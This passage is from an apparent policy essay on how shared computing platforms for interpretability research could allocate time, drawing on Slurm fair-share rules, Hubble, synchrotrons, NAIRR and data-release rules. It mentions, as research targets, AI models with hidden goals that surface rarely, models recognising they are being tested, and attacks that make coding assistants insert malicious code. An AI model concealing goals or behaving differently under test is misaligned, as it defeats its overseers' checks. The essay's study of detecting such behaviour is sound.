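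Pitt CRCD's *Job Scheduling Policy* does the reverse, giving smaller jobs more priority on three of the University of Pittsburgh's four clusters, including the one with GPUs. A short job can also run in a gap in the schedule if it won't delay a higher-priority one. But paying for hardware can raise a job's priority more than its size does. On the GPU cluster, waiting time, job size, job length and past use can together add at most 9,000 points, while the weight for groups using hardware they paid for is 50,000.

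Many research clusters, including Pittsburgh's, run Slurm, a program that manages the queue. Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* adds up several scores, each multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses. One of them is fair share, which lowers the priority of people who have used the machine heavily in recent days or weeks. In its classic form, Slurm calculates the score as

F = 2^(−U/S)

where S is the share of the machine that the operator has promised a group, and U is the group's share of recent use. A group that has used exactly its share scores 0.5, and one that has used twice its share scores 0.25. The newer default method ranks groups by S divided by U, which likewise puts light users first.

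Arizona State University uses a version that is easy to work through by hand. ASU Research Computing's *Slurm Fairshare Score* replaces the promised share with a fixed amount of use:

F = 2^(−recent use in core-hours / 10,000)

The weight given to recent use halves every week. One hour on an A100, a common research GPU, counts as 25 core-hours. The accompanying processor core and 4 GB of ordinary memory add one core-hour each, bringing the total to 27.

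Suppose a group trains sparse autoencoders on 32 A100s for a day. This counts as 32 × 27 × 24 = 20,736 core-hours. If the group then runs nothing else, its score recovers as follows (ignoring the slight decay during that day).

| Time since the run | Use still counted | Fair-share score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,736 | 0.24 |
| 1 week | 10,368 | 0.49 |
| 2 weeks | 5,184 | 0.70 |
| 4 weeks | 1,296 | 0.91 |

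A researcher who spends an hour patching activations on one A100 uses 27 core-hours and keeps a fair-share score of 0.998. In a sample Slurm configuration, that score is worth up to 10,000 priority points and waiting time at most 1,000, so the researcher would start about 7,600 points ahead of the autoencoder group. If light users kept submitting jobs of the same size, they would go ahead of the group for nearly four weeks, however long its next job had been waiting.

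Fair share never cuts anyone off. The autoencoder group can still run whenever the machine would otherwise be idle, so the rule has little effect on a quiet system. On a busy system, it slows research that needs heavy use week after week. The operator can reduce this effect by making past use lose weight faster. If Arizona State halved the weight of past use every two days, the group's score would be back to 0.88 after one week.

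The University of Chicago's Data Science Institute uses a two-day half-life in its fair-share scoring and counts some kinds of work more heavily than others. Under its *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, ordinary jobs can run for 12 hours by default, and more urgent jobs may interrupt them with five minutes' warning. A researcher who wants to work interactively and see each result immediately can have one session of up to four hours. That session starts sooner, but each hour lowers the fair-share score eight times as much as an ordinary hour.

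Chicago sets this penalty to stop people using interactive sessions for everything, and occasional use lowers their priority only slightly. In interpretability, though, the penalty would favour researchers who can list all their runs in advance. Someone who patches one layer, looks at the result and then decides where to patch next would lose priority much faster. Much exploratory work proceeds this way because the researcher does not yet know which part of the model matters.

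How a platform defines use also affects which experiments people attempt. Slurm's documentation gives the example of a job that occupies one processor core and nearly all of a node's memory. If the operator charges only for processors, the job is billed as 1 unit, although nobody else can do much with the rest of the node. If the operator also charges for memory, the job is billed as 16 units. A shared interpretability platform faces the same choice when one group wants a model that nobody else is using. Charging the group for the memory the model occupies would discourage people from studying unpopular models. If the platform charged only for computing, all its users would share the cost of keeping the model loaded.

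### Recurring time at synchrotrons

Biologists use intense X-rays from synchrotrons, a type of particle accelerator, to work out the structure of proteins from crystals. A laboratory can't say months ahead which crystals it will have, and many prove useless once they are in the beam. Facilities such as Diamond in Britain and the ESRF in France therefore offer block allocations, in which several laboratories apply together, receive beam time at regular intervals, and decide among themselves which samples to bring. Reviewers assess the overall programme instead of each sample.

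It is hard to tell how much this arrangement adds to scientific output, because laboratories with a steady supply of crystals have the most reason to apply for a block and would probably produce more structures under any system. A fair test would compare laboratories that hold blocks with similar ones that had to submit a proposal for each project.

INCITE, which allocates time on supercomputers, discourages "umbrella proposals", Berrill and colleagues' term for collections of loosely related projects. It prefers teams that follow a common plan, which suits a single large simulation better than a laboratory whose next experiment depends on the result of the last.

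A block allocation might give a laboratory six hours a week on Llama 405B for a year. A student there could try an unusual idea in one session and abandon it in the next without having to defend it to reviewers. But the head of the laboratory would decide which ideas got time, and a newcomer would have to find a group willing to share.

### What fits within a quota

Slow downloads made patching easier than training sparse autoencoders in the European pilot, and a larger model widens the gap. Each layer of Llama 405B represents a token with 16,384 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, that is

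16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per token

Storing a single layer's activations for a billion tokens therefore takes about 33 TB. The table compares this with three other experiments. One trains a probe, a simple classifier that is meant to detect a property from the activations, such as whether the model is responding to a test.

| Experiment on Llama 405B | What the researcher saves | Size |
|---|---|---|
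| Patching sweep of 1,260 runs | The scores for "Paris" and "Rome" in each run | 5 KB |
| Probe on one layer | One token's activation from each of 10,000 prompts | 328 MB |
| Sparse autoencoder on one layer | Activations for a billion tokens | 33 TB |
| Sparse autoencoders on all 126 layers | Activations for a billion tokens at every layer | 4,100 TB |

Downloading 33 TB at a full gigabit per second takes about three days. If a platform limited each user to 100 GB a day, the same download would take almost 11 months. Researchers could still run the patching sweep and train the probe without noticing the limit. Saving the activations from all 126 layers would be difficult even on Frontier, where INCITE requires a specific justification for more than 1,000 TB of temporary storage.

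Researchers can avoid downloading the activations by training the autoencoder on the server, as NDIF allows, and discarding each batch after use. An autoencoder that splits the layer's activations into 131,072 parts has about 4.3 billion weights, so the researcher would need to download only about 9 GB after training.

But training on the server still takes a lot of computing time. Running a billion tokens through Llama 405B requires about 8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, two per parameter per token. Eight H200 GPUs at 40% of their peak speed would need about three days, or half that if each run stopped at a middle layer. The patching sweep processes only about 12,600 tokens for a ten-token prompt.

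On a platform with one large node, training the autoencoder would slow down everyone else's work for those three days. Under Chicago's 12-hour limit, the researcher would have to split the training into six jobs and save progress between them. A quota that seems generous for patching could be too small to train the autoencoder. But many later studies can use the same trained autoencoder, so a platform might reasonably treat it as a shared resource instead of counting all the computing time against the quota of the group that trained it.

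Searches for rare behaviour also need a lot of time, and a quota can make their results misleading. Suppose a model with a hidden goal reveals it in one run out of 10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If a model with a hidden goal reveals it in about 1 in 10,000 runs, a project with 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Reaching 95% takes roughly 30,000 runs. If the chance that the model has a hidden goal is 20% at the start, finding nothing in 1,000 runs lowers it only to 18%, while finding nothing in 30,000 runs lowers it to about 1%. Thirty groups with 1,000 runs each could learn as much, but only if they searched for the same behaviour with different prompts and pooled their results.

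## What happens when capacity is reserved for chosen topics?

On a busy platform, one search that needs 30,000 runs will often lose out to thirty projects that need 1,000 runs each. An operator who thinks the search matters more can create a set-aside, which is capacity kept out of the normal competition. Most set-asides are for a subject, such as a new virus or AI safety. Some give the head of a facility time to use at their own discretion, and Hubble's best-known picture of distant galaxies was taken with such time.

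### Ten days on an empty patch of sky

In 1995 Robert Williams, then the director of STScI, wanted to point Hubble at an unremarkable patch of sky for days. He hoped to see galaxies so distant that their light had set out when the universe was young. Colleagues told him it was a waste of telescope time, according to *When Hubble Stared at Nothing for 100 Hours* (Drake, 2015). They also doubted that Hubble could detect such distant galaxies at all, because their light would be spread too thinly. In an oral history from NASA (2025), Ray Villard, who worked on Hubble's public outreach, connects this doubt with a paper by John Bahcall, "the great godfather of Hubble".

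Spending days photographing nothing would have been especially damaging then, because astronauts had only recently corrected Hubble's optics and the multibillion-dollar project had a poor reputation. Williams told Drake that the allocation committee "would never have approved such a long, risky project". But as director he controlled 10% of the telescope's time, and he was prepared to resign if the observations went badly.

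Hubble took 342 exposures over ten days in December 1995, covering a patch of sky about a thirtieth as wide as the full moon. They showed more than 3,000 galaxies, some roughly 12 billion years old. Astronomers raised their estimate of the number of galaxies in the universe fivefold, to 50 billion. Many of the young galaxies had irregular shapes and were colliding. NASA also reported signs of a large population of galaxies from the universe's first billion years. Robert Kirshner, an astronomer who had thought the project a bad idea, admitted to Drake that he had been wrong.

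The image also changed how astronomers worked. Williams had asked for the Keck telescopes in Hawaii to observe the same patch, and the combined data gave astronomers a quicker way to estimate the distances of faint galaxies. Astronomers later used Hubble to repeat the experiment in the southern sky, and in 2004 they made a million-second exposure that showed even more galaxies.

The project was less of a gamble than this story suggests. *The Hubble Deep Field*, by Williams, Blacker and colleagues, cites earlier Hubble programmes that had resolved distant galaxies and found that they looked different from nearby ones. Williams also consulted an advisory committee. *How the HDF Came to Be*, an account by one of its members, describes a "rather rambling discussion" in March 1995. The members disagreed about whether to choose an empty field or an interesting one, and nobody argued for more than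 two colour filters. Williams and his staff then narrowed about 20 candidate regions to one, in a part of the sky where Hubble can observe up to twice as efficiently, and used four filters.

The filters mattered because astronomers can estimate a galaxy's distance from its brightness in several colours. According to the same committee member, telescopes on the ground had already taken images almost as deep. Astronomers lacked sharp images in several colours because the ultraviolet and blue exposures took more telescope time than most Hubble users were given. This gap could appear even if no reviewer disliked the idea, because ordinary awards were too small to fill it. A block of about 150 orbits was large enough.

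A single success can't show that discretionary time is a good policy. Astronomers remember this project because it worked, but a fair assessment would count every project Hubble's directors chose, including those that found little. The same 150 orbits could have gone to fifteen programmes of ten orbits each. The director's reserve also protected the idea from competition. Some committee members asked whether other astronomers should have a chance to propose something better, but they got little support.

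The nearest equivalent to the Hubble deep field on an interpretability platform might be a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of a very large model. It too would exceed an ordinary quota and would serve many groups rather than answer one particular question. The Hubble example suggests that an operator could justify such a project but should first ask users for competing ideas.

### Rapid access in the pandemic

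In January 2020, days after scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, a group at Lübeck University began producing its main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. Once the group had crystals, it asked the BESSY II synchrotron in Berlin for beam time and collected detailed data three days later. The researchers solved the enzyme's structure in early February and published it in March, as *The macromolecular crystallography beamlines of the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin at the BESSY II* describes.

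Scientists at Diamond, the British synchrotron, then tested which small molecular fragments stick to the enzyme, because chemists can build a drug from those that do. They found 74 promising hits and made all the results public. *Open science approaches to COVID-19* notes that the COVID Moonshot, an open project to design a drug, used these results. Fast access shortened only the early part of this work. Walsh, Grimes and Stuart (2021) write in *Diamond Light Source* that a safe, effective treatment typically takes more than a decade to develop.

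Access to supercomputers opened almost as quickly. Through the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, American government agencies, companies and universities offered free computing time. Talks began on 11 March 2020, the White House announced the Consortium on 22 March, and the first proposal arrived two days later. By 15 May it had 50 active projects, according to an NSF timeline.

The organisers saved time by using NSF's existing proposal review system. They limited each proposal to three pages and kept the mission narrow, as the Belfer Center explains. One committee judged the science and another matched approved projects to machines. The reviewers were still selective. By 1 July the Consortium had received more than 148 proposals and approved 78, about half, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020).

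PRACE, which shared out time on Europe's largest supercomputers, normally took five months to answer a proposal. For its Covid call, reviewers finished in a few days and the computing centres allocated time in about a week. PRACE moved this fast partly because it had planned a fast track for crises long before the pandemic, according to ICIQ, a Spanish chemistry institute whose researcher Núria López helped steer PRACE's science.

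It is much harder to find out what the pandemic work displaced. The Consortium's members contributed time on machines they already had, so other projects had to wait only if those machines would otherwise have been full. There seems to be no published count of delayed projects at either the supercomputers or the synchrotrons. An interpretability platform that opened a rapid route could avoid this gap by recording which jobs it postponed and for how long.

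Rapid access also favours people who are ready to use it. Getting X-ray access in three days helps a laboratory that already has crystals. Similarly, if a company released a model that behaved dangerously, an interpretability platform could load it within days, but groups with working code and a trained team would gain the most.

The pandemic is an easier case than AI safety, which has no clear boundary and no obvious point at which the work is finished. Reviewers could readily tell whether a proposal concerned the coronavirus, and the reserve had a natural end. The COVID-19 HPC Consortium stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022 but let existing projects keep their time, according to its own account, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*.

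### An American programme that put safe AI first

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, data and AI models from government agencies and companies. It has tried something close to reserving capacity for safety research. The NAIRR Task Force (2022) designed the programme and made trustworthy AI one of its four goals. The pilot began in January 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI, and its first call went further.

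That call emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of research as examples, including making models more interpretable, defending them against attacks, and checking that they obey safety guarantees. The NAIRR Pilot would consider other subjects, such as healthcare and the environment, only "secondarily". Reviewers also judged whether a team was ready and could make progress soon, since projects had to finish within six months. The call gave safety research strong preference but did not reserve a fixed share of time for it.

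The first 35 awards followed in May 2024. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on privacy and on the safety and security of language models, as well as projects to map permafrost, identify crop pests and build an AI model for aquatic science. Reviewers had evidently used their freedom to choose projects outside the main theme, but the announcement doesn't give the number of projects within or outside it.

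University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* describes a later call that included safety as one of thirteen areas, extended projects to twelve months, and promised monthly decisions. The table shows how the wording changed.

| Date | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "advance trustworthy AI" | One of four goals for the planned programme |
| Early 2024 | "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" | Main theme of the first call |
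| Undated later call | "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" | One of thirteen areas |
| April 2025 | "Advance public trust in AI" | One of four programme goals |
| 2026 | "Advance AI interpretability, security and trust" | One of four programme goals |

The pilot's organisers had planned to broaden it from the start, so the change of administration in January 2025 doesn't necessarily explain why the safety theme ended. When the first call opened, *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals* (Dillon, 2024) reported that the organisers expected an open call to follow. The Rhode Island notice has no date, so we can't tell from it which administration was in office when the new wording appeared.

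Interpretability has become more prominent. In 2024 it was one item in a list of examples, and by 2026 NSF had made it part of a headline goal, although the agency now justified the programme by its fit with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The programme also helps to run NDIF, which NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists among the projects that use the programme's resources, along with a study of how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. "Safety" has become less prominent as a label. NSF did not use the word when it announced a permanent operations centre in September 2026. Bruch (2026) puts the centre's budget at $35 million over five years.

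The strong preference for safety lasted one call, but support for some of the same research continued under other names. The available award totals are not broken down by topic, so it is unknown whether that research grew or shrank. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported 350 approved projects from more than 600 requests, and by September 2026 NSF counted over 800 projects.

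Anyone could produce a rough count, since the first call said the title and abstract of every supported project would be published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* used a similar method on NSF's research grants. It drew 100 abstracts from each year and looked for work on interpretability, safety and robustness, fairness, and privacy. If 10 abstracts in a sample of 100 concerned interpretability, the true share could plausibly be between about 5% and 17%. There are only about 800 NAIRR projects, so a researcher could classify them all and avoid this imprecision.

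Some companies that donate to the programme also specify topics for their gifts. During the pilot, OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. These gifts cover use of the models but not study of their internals. They are also small next to the $24 million of computing that NVIDIA promised, and NSF lists no required subject for that gift.

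European public computing is a looser comparison. In April 2026 EuroHPC, which runs the European Union's shared supercomputers, opened a €25 million call to coordinate its AI centres. ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026) includes trustworthiness among the call's aims. But the money is for cooperation between centres, not for computing time on safety research, and the call doesn't show whether any centre reserves such time. The British call for time on Isambard-AI did select projects by priority area, which shows that funders can favour safety research when they allocate time on a public computer.

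### Nanda, Bau and the purpose of interpretability

Anyone who reserves platform time for safety has to decide which interpretability research contributes to it, and researchers disagree about this. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants to judge its work by progress on concrete safety problems. David Bau, who leads NDIF, thinks researchers in the field also need to follow their curiosity.

Nanda's approach depends on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problem a researcher cares about. For example, someone who wants to detect hidden goals could first try to find goals that colleagues have planted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new techniques only when those fail. Researchers may explore freely for a limited time, but should then test what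 they learned on a proxy task.

The best argument for this approach is that, without a test, researchers can fool themselves. Nanda's team had good reasons to expect better detectors from sparse autoencoders, and mostly didn't get them. On a shared platform, such mistakes also use up other people's time. If a well-chosen prompt can reveal a hidden goal, it is hard to justify spending three days training an autoencoder on the only large node.

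Critics reply that researchers can end up pursuing a chosen metric instead of the understanding it was meant to measure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a similar objection but concedes that a slow bet on understanding is hard to sell when people want safety results quickly. A method might score well at detecting planted goals, which can be unrealistically easy to find, and then miss a goal that arose another way. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that nobody could have predicted the practical effects of Newton's or Darwin's theories, especially before the theories existed.

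Bau gave his answer at a workshop in December 2025 and published it as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He says that in 1600, Venetian glassmakers were doing valuable practical work grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope that magnified twenty times. He showed the city's senators that it could reveal ships long before the naked eye could see them, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing useful to see, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar moment, because people can now take apart a second kind of intelligence and ask what thinking is.

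Bau's case is strongest when curiosity-driven research produces an idea that safety research needs. He doubts that a hidden goal is enough to make a model a liar. He thinks lying involves intending to give someone a false belief, so a deeper study of deception would examine how models represent what other people believe. A reviewer who wanted a better lie detector this year might reject that study, even though without it nobody would know exactly what the detector should measure.

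Galileo is a weaker example than he seems. A reader objected that he was not idly curious when he looked up, because he had long worked on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the post. Galileo also owned his telescope, so he could observe Jupiter every clear night without taking anyone else's turn, whereas a curious user of a shared 405-billion-parameter model makes other people wait.

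The Hubble Deep Field is a better precedent for Bau's position, because it used a scarce public instrument and did not aim to answer one specific question. But Williams had evidence that distant galaxies would be visible and a careful plan for observing them. The example therefore supports curiosity-driven research with some preparation, which is close to what Bau says after his correction.

Nanda and Bau disagree less than the contrast suggests. Nanda accepts exploratory work, and he addresses his advice to researchers who share his team's goals, not to the operators of public platforms. Bau includes detecting deception among his laboratory's aims. They differ mainly on what should happen when an exploratory project has produced interesting results but no practical ones. Nanda would ask for a result on a proxy task before continuing, while Bau would be more willing to continue if the scientific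 question was important.

A platform would have to settle this question whenever researchers on such a project asked for more time. If it applied Nanda's test to everyone, researchers studying how models represent language or belief would have to show a practical use early. If it followed Bau, it would need another way to recognise unproductive projects. Nanda's warning about "rabbit holes" is fair, and Bau's post does not explain how to avoid them.

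### How a safety set-aside can fail

The most obvious danger is that researchers will describe their existing projects as safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses a related problem inside AI companies. Outsiders can detect how much computing power a company uses and whether it is training or running a model, but they find it harder to distinguish safety research from research on making models more capable. Some genuine safety research also makes models more capable.

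An example shows how much relabelling could matter. Suppose a platform has 1,000 GPU-hours to give out. Safety researchers request 200 hours and everyone else requests 1,800. If the operator reserves nothing and chooses at random among good projects, half of all requests succeed and safety researchers get 100 hours. Now suppose the operator reserves 200 hours for safety, but reviewers can't tell when a project has been relabelled as safety work.

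| Hours of requests relabelled as safety | Success rate in the reserve | Success rate elsewhere | Hours for genuine safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44% | 200 |
| 100 | 67% | 47% | 133 |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 100 |

Researchers gain by relabelling their projects as safety research until the two success rates are equal. Genuine safety research then gets the same 100 hours as it would with no reserve, yet the operator can report 200. In practice, reviewers would catch some of the relabelled projects, so the loss would usually be smaller. But an operator who counts only the hours awarded under a safety label can't tell how much safety research the reserve has added.

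Some projects that look like relabelled old work may be what the operator wants. A group that switches from studying how models recall facts to studying how they recognise that they are being tested may barely change its code, but its work becomes relevant to safety. Applicants for US National Institutes of Health grants respond most readily to calls close to their existing work, so capacity reserved for safety might attract many such projects. Reviewers should therefore ask what decision about an AI system the result could change, and give less weight to whether the proposal resembles the group's earlier papers.

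Tightening the definition makes relabelling harder but gives the funder more control over the research. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a programme for basic and applied research that focuses especially on deceptive behaviour, including flattery and knowingly harmful advice. That focus is reasonable for one philanthropic funder among several. But if the only platform with a large model adopted it, a group studying whether a model can detect that it is being tested might have to present its work as a study of deception.

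A loose definition has the opposite problem. The first NAIRR call counted improvements in accuracy, the control of bias, and privacy as part of safe and trustworthy AI. All of these are worth studying, but a programme could give every award to such work and produce no findings about hidden goals. If the operator published only a single total for "safe and trustworthy AI", readers could not tell that this had happened.

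Political change can discourage research on a subject even when the funder still supports it. NAIRR's wording changed repeatedly between 2022 and 2026, and a doctoral student may need several years to learn and use a method. Students who expect the preferred wording to change have a reason to choose topics that would fit any version. Security is safer in this respect than searching for goals that may not exist. This is an inference from the incentives, since nobody seems to have surveyed NAIRR's applicants about it. An operator can limit the damage by honouring existing allocations when priorities change, as the Covid consortium did when it closed.

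### The bias of having no set-aside

A platform without a safety reserve still favours some research over other research. In the example above, safety research got 100 hours because its researchers had requested a tenth of the total. If half of them had not applied because they expected their long searches to fail, safety research would have received about 53 hours.

Demand also depends on who has had money and equipment. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* argues that AI companies can afford to study how their models work but have commercial reasons to put "shiny products" first, while universities have better incentives but too few GPUs. The centre is an advocacy group, and its argument supports public computing in general more directly than it supports reserving capacity for safety research. But if the argument is right, current demand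 understates how much safety research universities would do if they could count on access.

A more basic reason not to rely on demand alone is that platform users who divide the time among themselves have little reason to consider how research benefits others. A researcher who finds a hidden goal in a widely used model helps everyone who uses that model, and most of that benefit goes to people who have no vote in the allocation. Others also benefit from a null result that makes a model's release safer to approve, and from a replication that shows an earlier detector doesn't work.

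These arguments justify some deliberate support for safety, but not a particular amount. A reserve of 5% might be too small for one serious search on a large model, while 50% could push out the basic research that Bau defends and that later safety methods may need. Demand is a poor guide to the right size for the same reason it is a poor guide to the right topics. An operator could start with a modest share for a fixed period, return unused hours to the general pool, and ask the researchers who were turned away what they would have studied.

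## How do data-release rules affect who makes discoveries and how careful they are?

When a project finishes, the operator has to decide when other researchers may use its data. Observatories usually give the team that proposed an observation an exclusive access period, during which nobody else can use the data. Planning an observation and writing the proposal can take months, and few people would do it if a faster group could download the results the same evening and publish first. But a good telescope image contains far more than one team is looking for, and the rest goes unused until the exclusive period ends.

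Nobody seems to have measured how release rules affect the users of interpretability platforms. The evidence on such rules comes from fields that use telescopes, protein crystals, satellite images and laboratory mice, and some of it applies to these platforms better than the rest.

### A year alone with the data

STScI's *JWST Data Rights and Duplications* gives small and medium-sized JWST projects a 12-month exclusive period by default, counted separately for each visit to a target. Teams can instead choose six months, three months or none. Large projects have no exclusive period unless the team convinces the reviewers that it needs one. The same goes for Treasury projects, which collect data for many kinds of later research.

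*JWST Cycle 5 Science Highlights* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that 2,275 of the 8,009 awarded hours, or 28%, had no exclusive period. Most of those hours probably went to the eight Large and three Treasury projects it lists, which total about 1,600 hours and have no exclusive period by default. If all eleven kept the default, the remaining 700 or so hours went to calibration projects and to smaller teams that gave up their year of exclusive access.

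Some applicants waive exclusivity to improve their chances of getting time, so those smaller teams may not have been acting out of generosity. Williams found that projects without an exclusive period receive more hours. But this is partly due to the rule for large projects, and the pattern disappears among projects of about 34 hours or less.

JWST's exclusive period is valuable because STScI also restricts repeat observations. A new observation counts as a potential duplicate if it has the same target, instrument, mode and spectral settings as an earlier one, and an exposure time within a factor of four. Anyone proposing one has to justify it, so a rival can't easily collect its own copy of the data while the first team is still working. This allows STScI to be open about each team's plans. Its *JWST Proposal Submission Policies* make the titles, abstracts, targets and exposures of accepted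 projects public but keep the attached PDFs confidential.

Some people have wanted to abolish the exclusive period. While astronomers were applying for JWST's second year, *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data* reported that NASA's agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies set the period at one year, so any change would require revising those agreements. STScI later surveyed astronomers and stated in its Cycle 4 rules that it had not made a decision. The 12-month default was still in place for Cycle 5.

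### What astronomers find in other people's data

Once the exclusive period ends, STScI's archive makes the data available to everyone. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu et al., 2025) counts a Hubble paper as archival if none of its authors belonged to the team that obtained the data. Archival papers outnumbered papers by the original teams within a decade of Hubble's launch and now appear more than three times as often. A second comparison also includes papers that combine a team's own data with other people's. In that comparison, the original teams published less than half as many papers as everyone else. Archival work therefore accounts for at least two-thirds of Hubble papers, and perhaps three-quarters.

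The true share may be even higher, because a paper counts as the original team's work even if just one member of a large team reuses the data ten years later with new colleagues.

These figures show that releasing data matters a great deal in the long run, but they don't help much in deciding whether a team should get a year of exclusive access or none. Hubble has been observing since 1990, so most of its archive would be public by now under either rule. JWST is more informative because it began science operations only in July 2022. Outsiders already write about a third of its papers. Some of those papers must have used data that STScI released immediately, but Shaw and colleagues don't report how many.

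Many teams also lose their year of exclusive access before they publish anything. Half of Hubble's observing programmes produced their first paper within 1.5 years of their last observation, and 80% had done so within 3.8 years. Some teams will have submitted a paper before the year ended, since journals take months, but others are still working when outsiders get the data.

The archive is useful partly because STScI corrects the data for the quirks of each instrument and documents the corrections. An interpretability platform would have to do something similar, because a file of activations is hard to reuse if nobody recorded the exact model version, the precision of the weights and the prompts.

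### Haste in the race for protein structures

The exclusive period is supposed to let a team work carefully without worrying about rivals. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how that worry affects the work of biologists who determine the structure of proteins, usually by taking crystals to a synchrotron. A public database, the Protein Data Bank, records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure. It also includes scores for how detailed the data are and how well the structure fits them, which let Hill and Stein separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein.

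Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first solved for its protein. They estimated how promising each structure had looked at the start by predicting its citations from facts already known, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. Teams were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to race each other for the promising structures. Scientists finished the promising structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

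The difficulty of solving important proteins doesn't seem to fully explain why the quality of work on them suffers. Adjusting for the size of the molecule hardly changed the result. Structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to solve a wide range of structures, provide a better check. They care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the cause, these groups' work on promising proteins should suffer as much as everyone else's, but it suffered less.

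Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought they had more competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The respondents came from several fields, so the effect is probably not limited to protein structures, although people may behave differently in a real race.

Later teams eventually repaired most of the damage, but the first improved version of a structure took 3.1 years on average to appear and usually required a new experiment. At $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeat experiments would have been unnecessary if the first team had taken its time.

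The decision each team faces is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that a rival publishes while the team does further checks, and L the share of the credit it loses by coming second. The checks are worthwhile for the team if

gain in credit from better work > p × L

Suppose a group has found an activation pattern that seems to show when a model detects that it is being tested, and wants another month to try it on a second model. If there is a 5% chance that another group will publish first during that month, and being second would lose them 20% of the credit, their expected loss from waiting is 1% of the credit. If they believe the chance is 27% and the loss would be 60%, the expected loss is about 16%, and they may well skip the second model, even though the field would learn just as much from the check.

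Scientists seem to exaggerate the danger of being scooped. The 877 structural biologists in one survey guessed they had a 27% chance of being beaten to publication. An article quoted by iSchools, an association of information schools, reports that they significantly overestimated both this risk and the harm it would do them. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though they were about 20% less likely to get into a top journal. Telling researchers the real odds might therefore reduce haste a little, and it is much less burdensome than an embargo.

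### Exclusive data or an exclusive question?

Hill and Stein did not study a change in release rules, so their results can't show how much more careful scientists would be with a longer exclusive period. But exclusive access to data did not stop teams from rushing in the races they studied. Each team had its X-ray data to itself until it submitted a structure, and still rushed because a rival with its own crystals could solve the same protein first.

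Structural biologists once had an informal solution. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it to finish. Based on Hill and Stein's model, this could work because getting crystals is uncertain, so it helps to have several teams trying. Once one team has them, the remaining work is fairly predictable, and a second team mostly adds pressure. The custom collapsed as the field grew and ran short of unsolved structures.

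Synchrotrons protect a team's data but don't reserve its research question. The ESRF, for example, gives the experimental team sole access to its data for three years and lets it ask for longer. This is longer than JWST's exclusive period, and it would let a doctoral student collect data early and use them throughout a thesis. But another laboratory can still grow the same crystals. The team also can't withhold the structure for as long as the raw data, because journals require authors to deposit the structure before publication, and the Protein Data Bank releases every deposit within a year by default.

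An interpretability platform that hosts open-weight models is closer to the protein race than to JWST. If a group finds something interesting in Llama 405B, anyone who hears about the idea can run the same experiment on the same model, so an embargo on the group's saved activations would hardly slow a rival. To protect the group as JWST does, the platform would have to refuse similar experiments from other users.

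Keeping a second team from studying the same question would usually do more harm than good. In interpretability, much of the uncertainty comes after researchers have a result, when they need to find out whether their explanation of it is right. A second team adds a lot at that stage because it may choose different prompts or notice a flaw. Hill and Stein mention a milder remedy that fits better, which is that some journals have promised to treat a paper that was narrowly beaten to publication as if it were new. A platform could support this by certifying when a group first ran its experiment.

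### Cheaper satellite images and freer mice

Release rules also influence who can work on a subject. The American Landsat programme has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 it was privately run, an image cost $4,400, and buyers were not allowed to share it. In 1995 the government took the programme back, the price fell to $2,500, and scientists could share images for free. A study of how three places had changed needs at least six images, two of each place, so its minimum cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images.

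Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, measured the effect by comparing parts of the world that had many usable images by 1985 with parts that had far fewer because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper access should have mattered more in places with many images, and it did. After 1995, the number of papers about these places roughly tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold.

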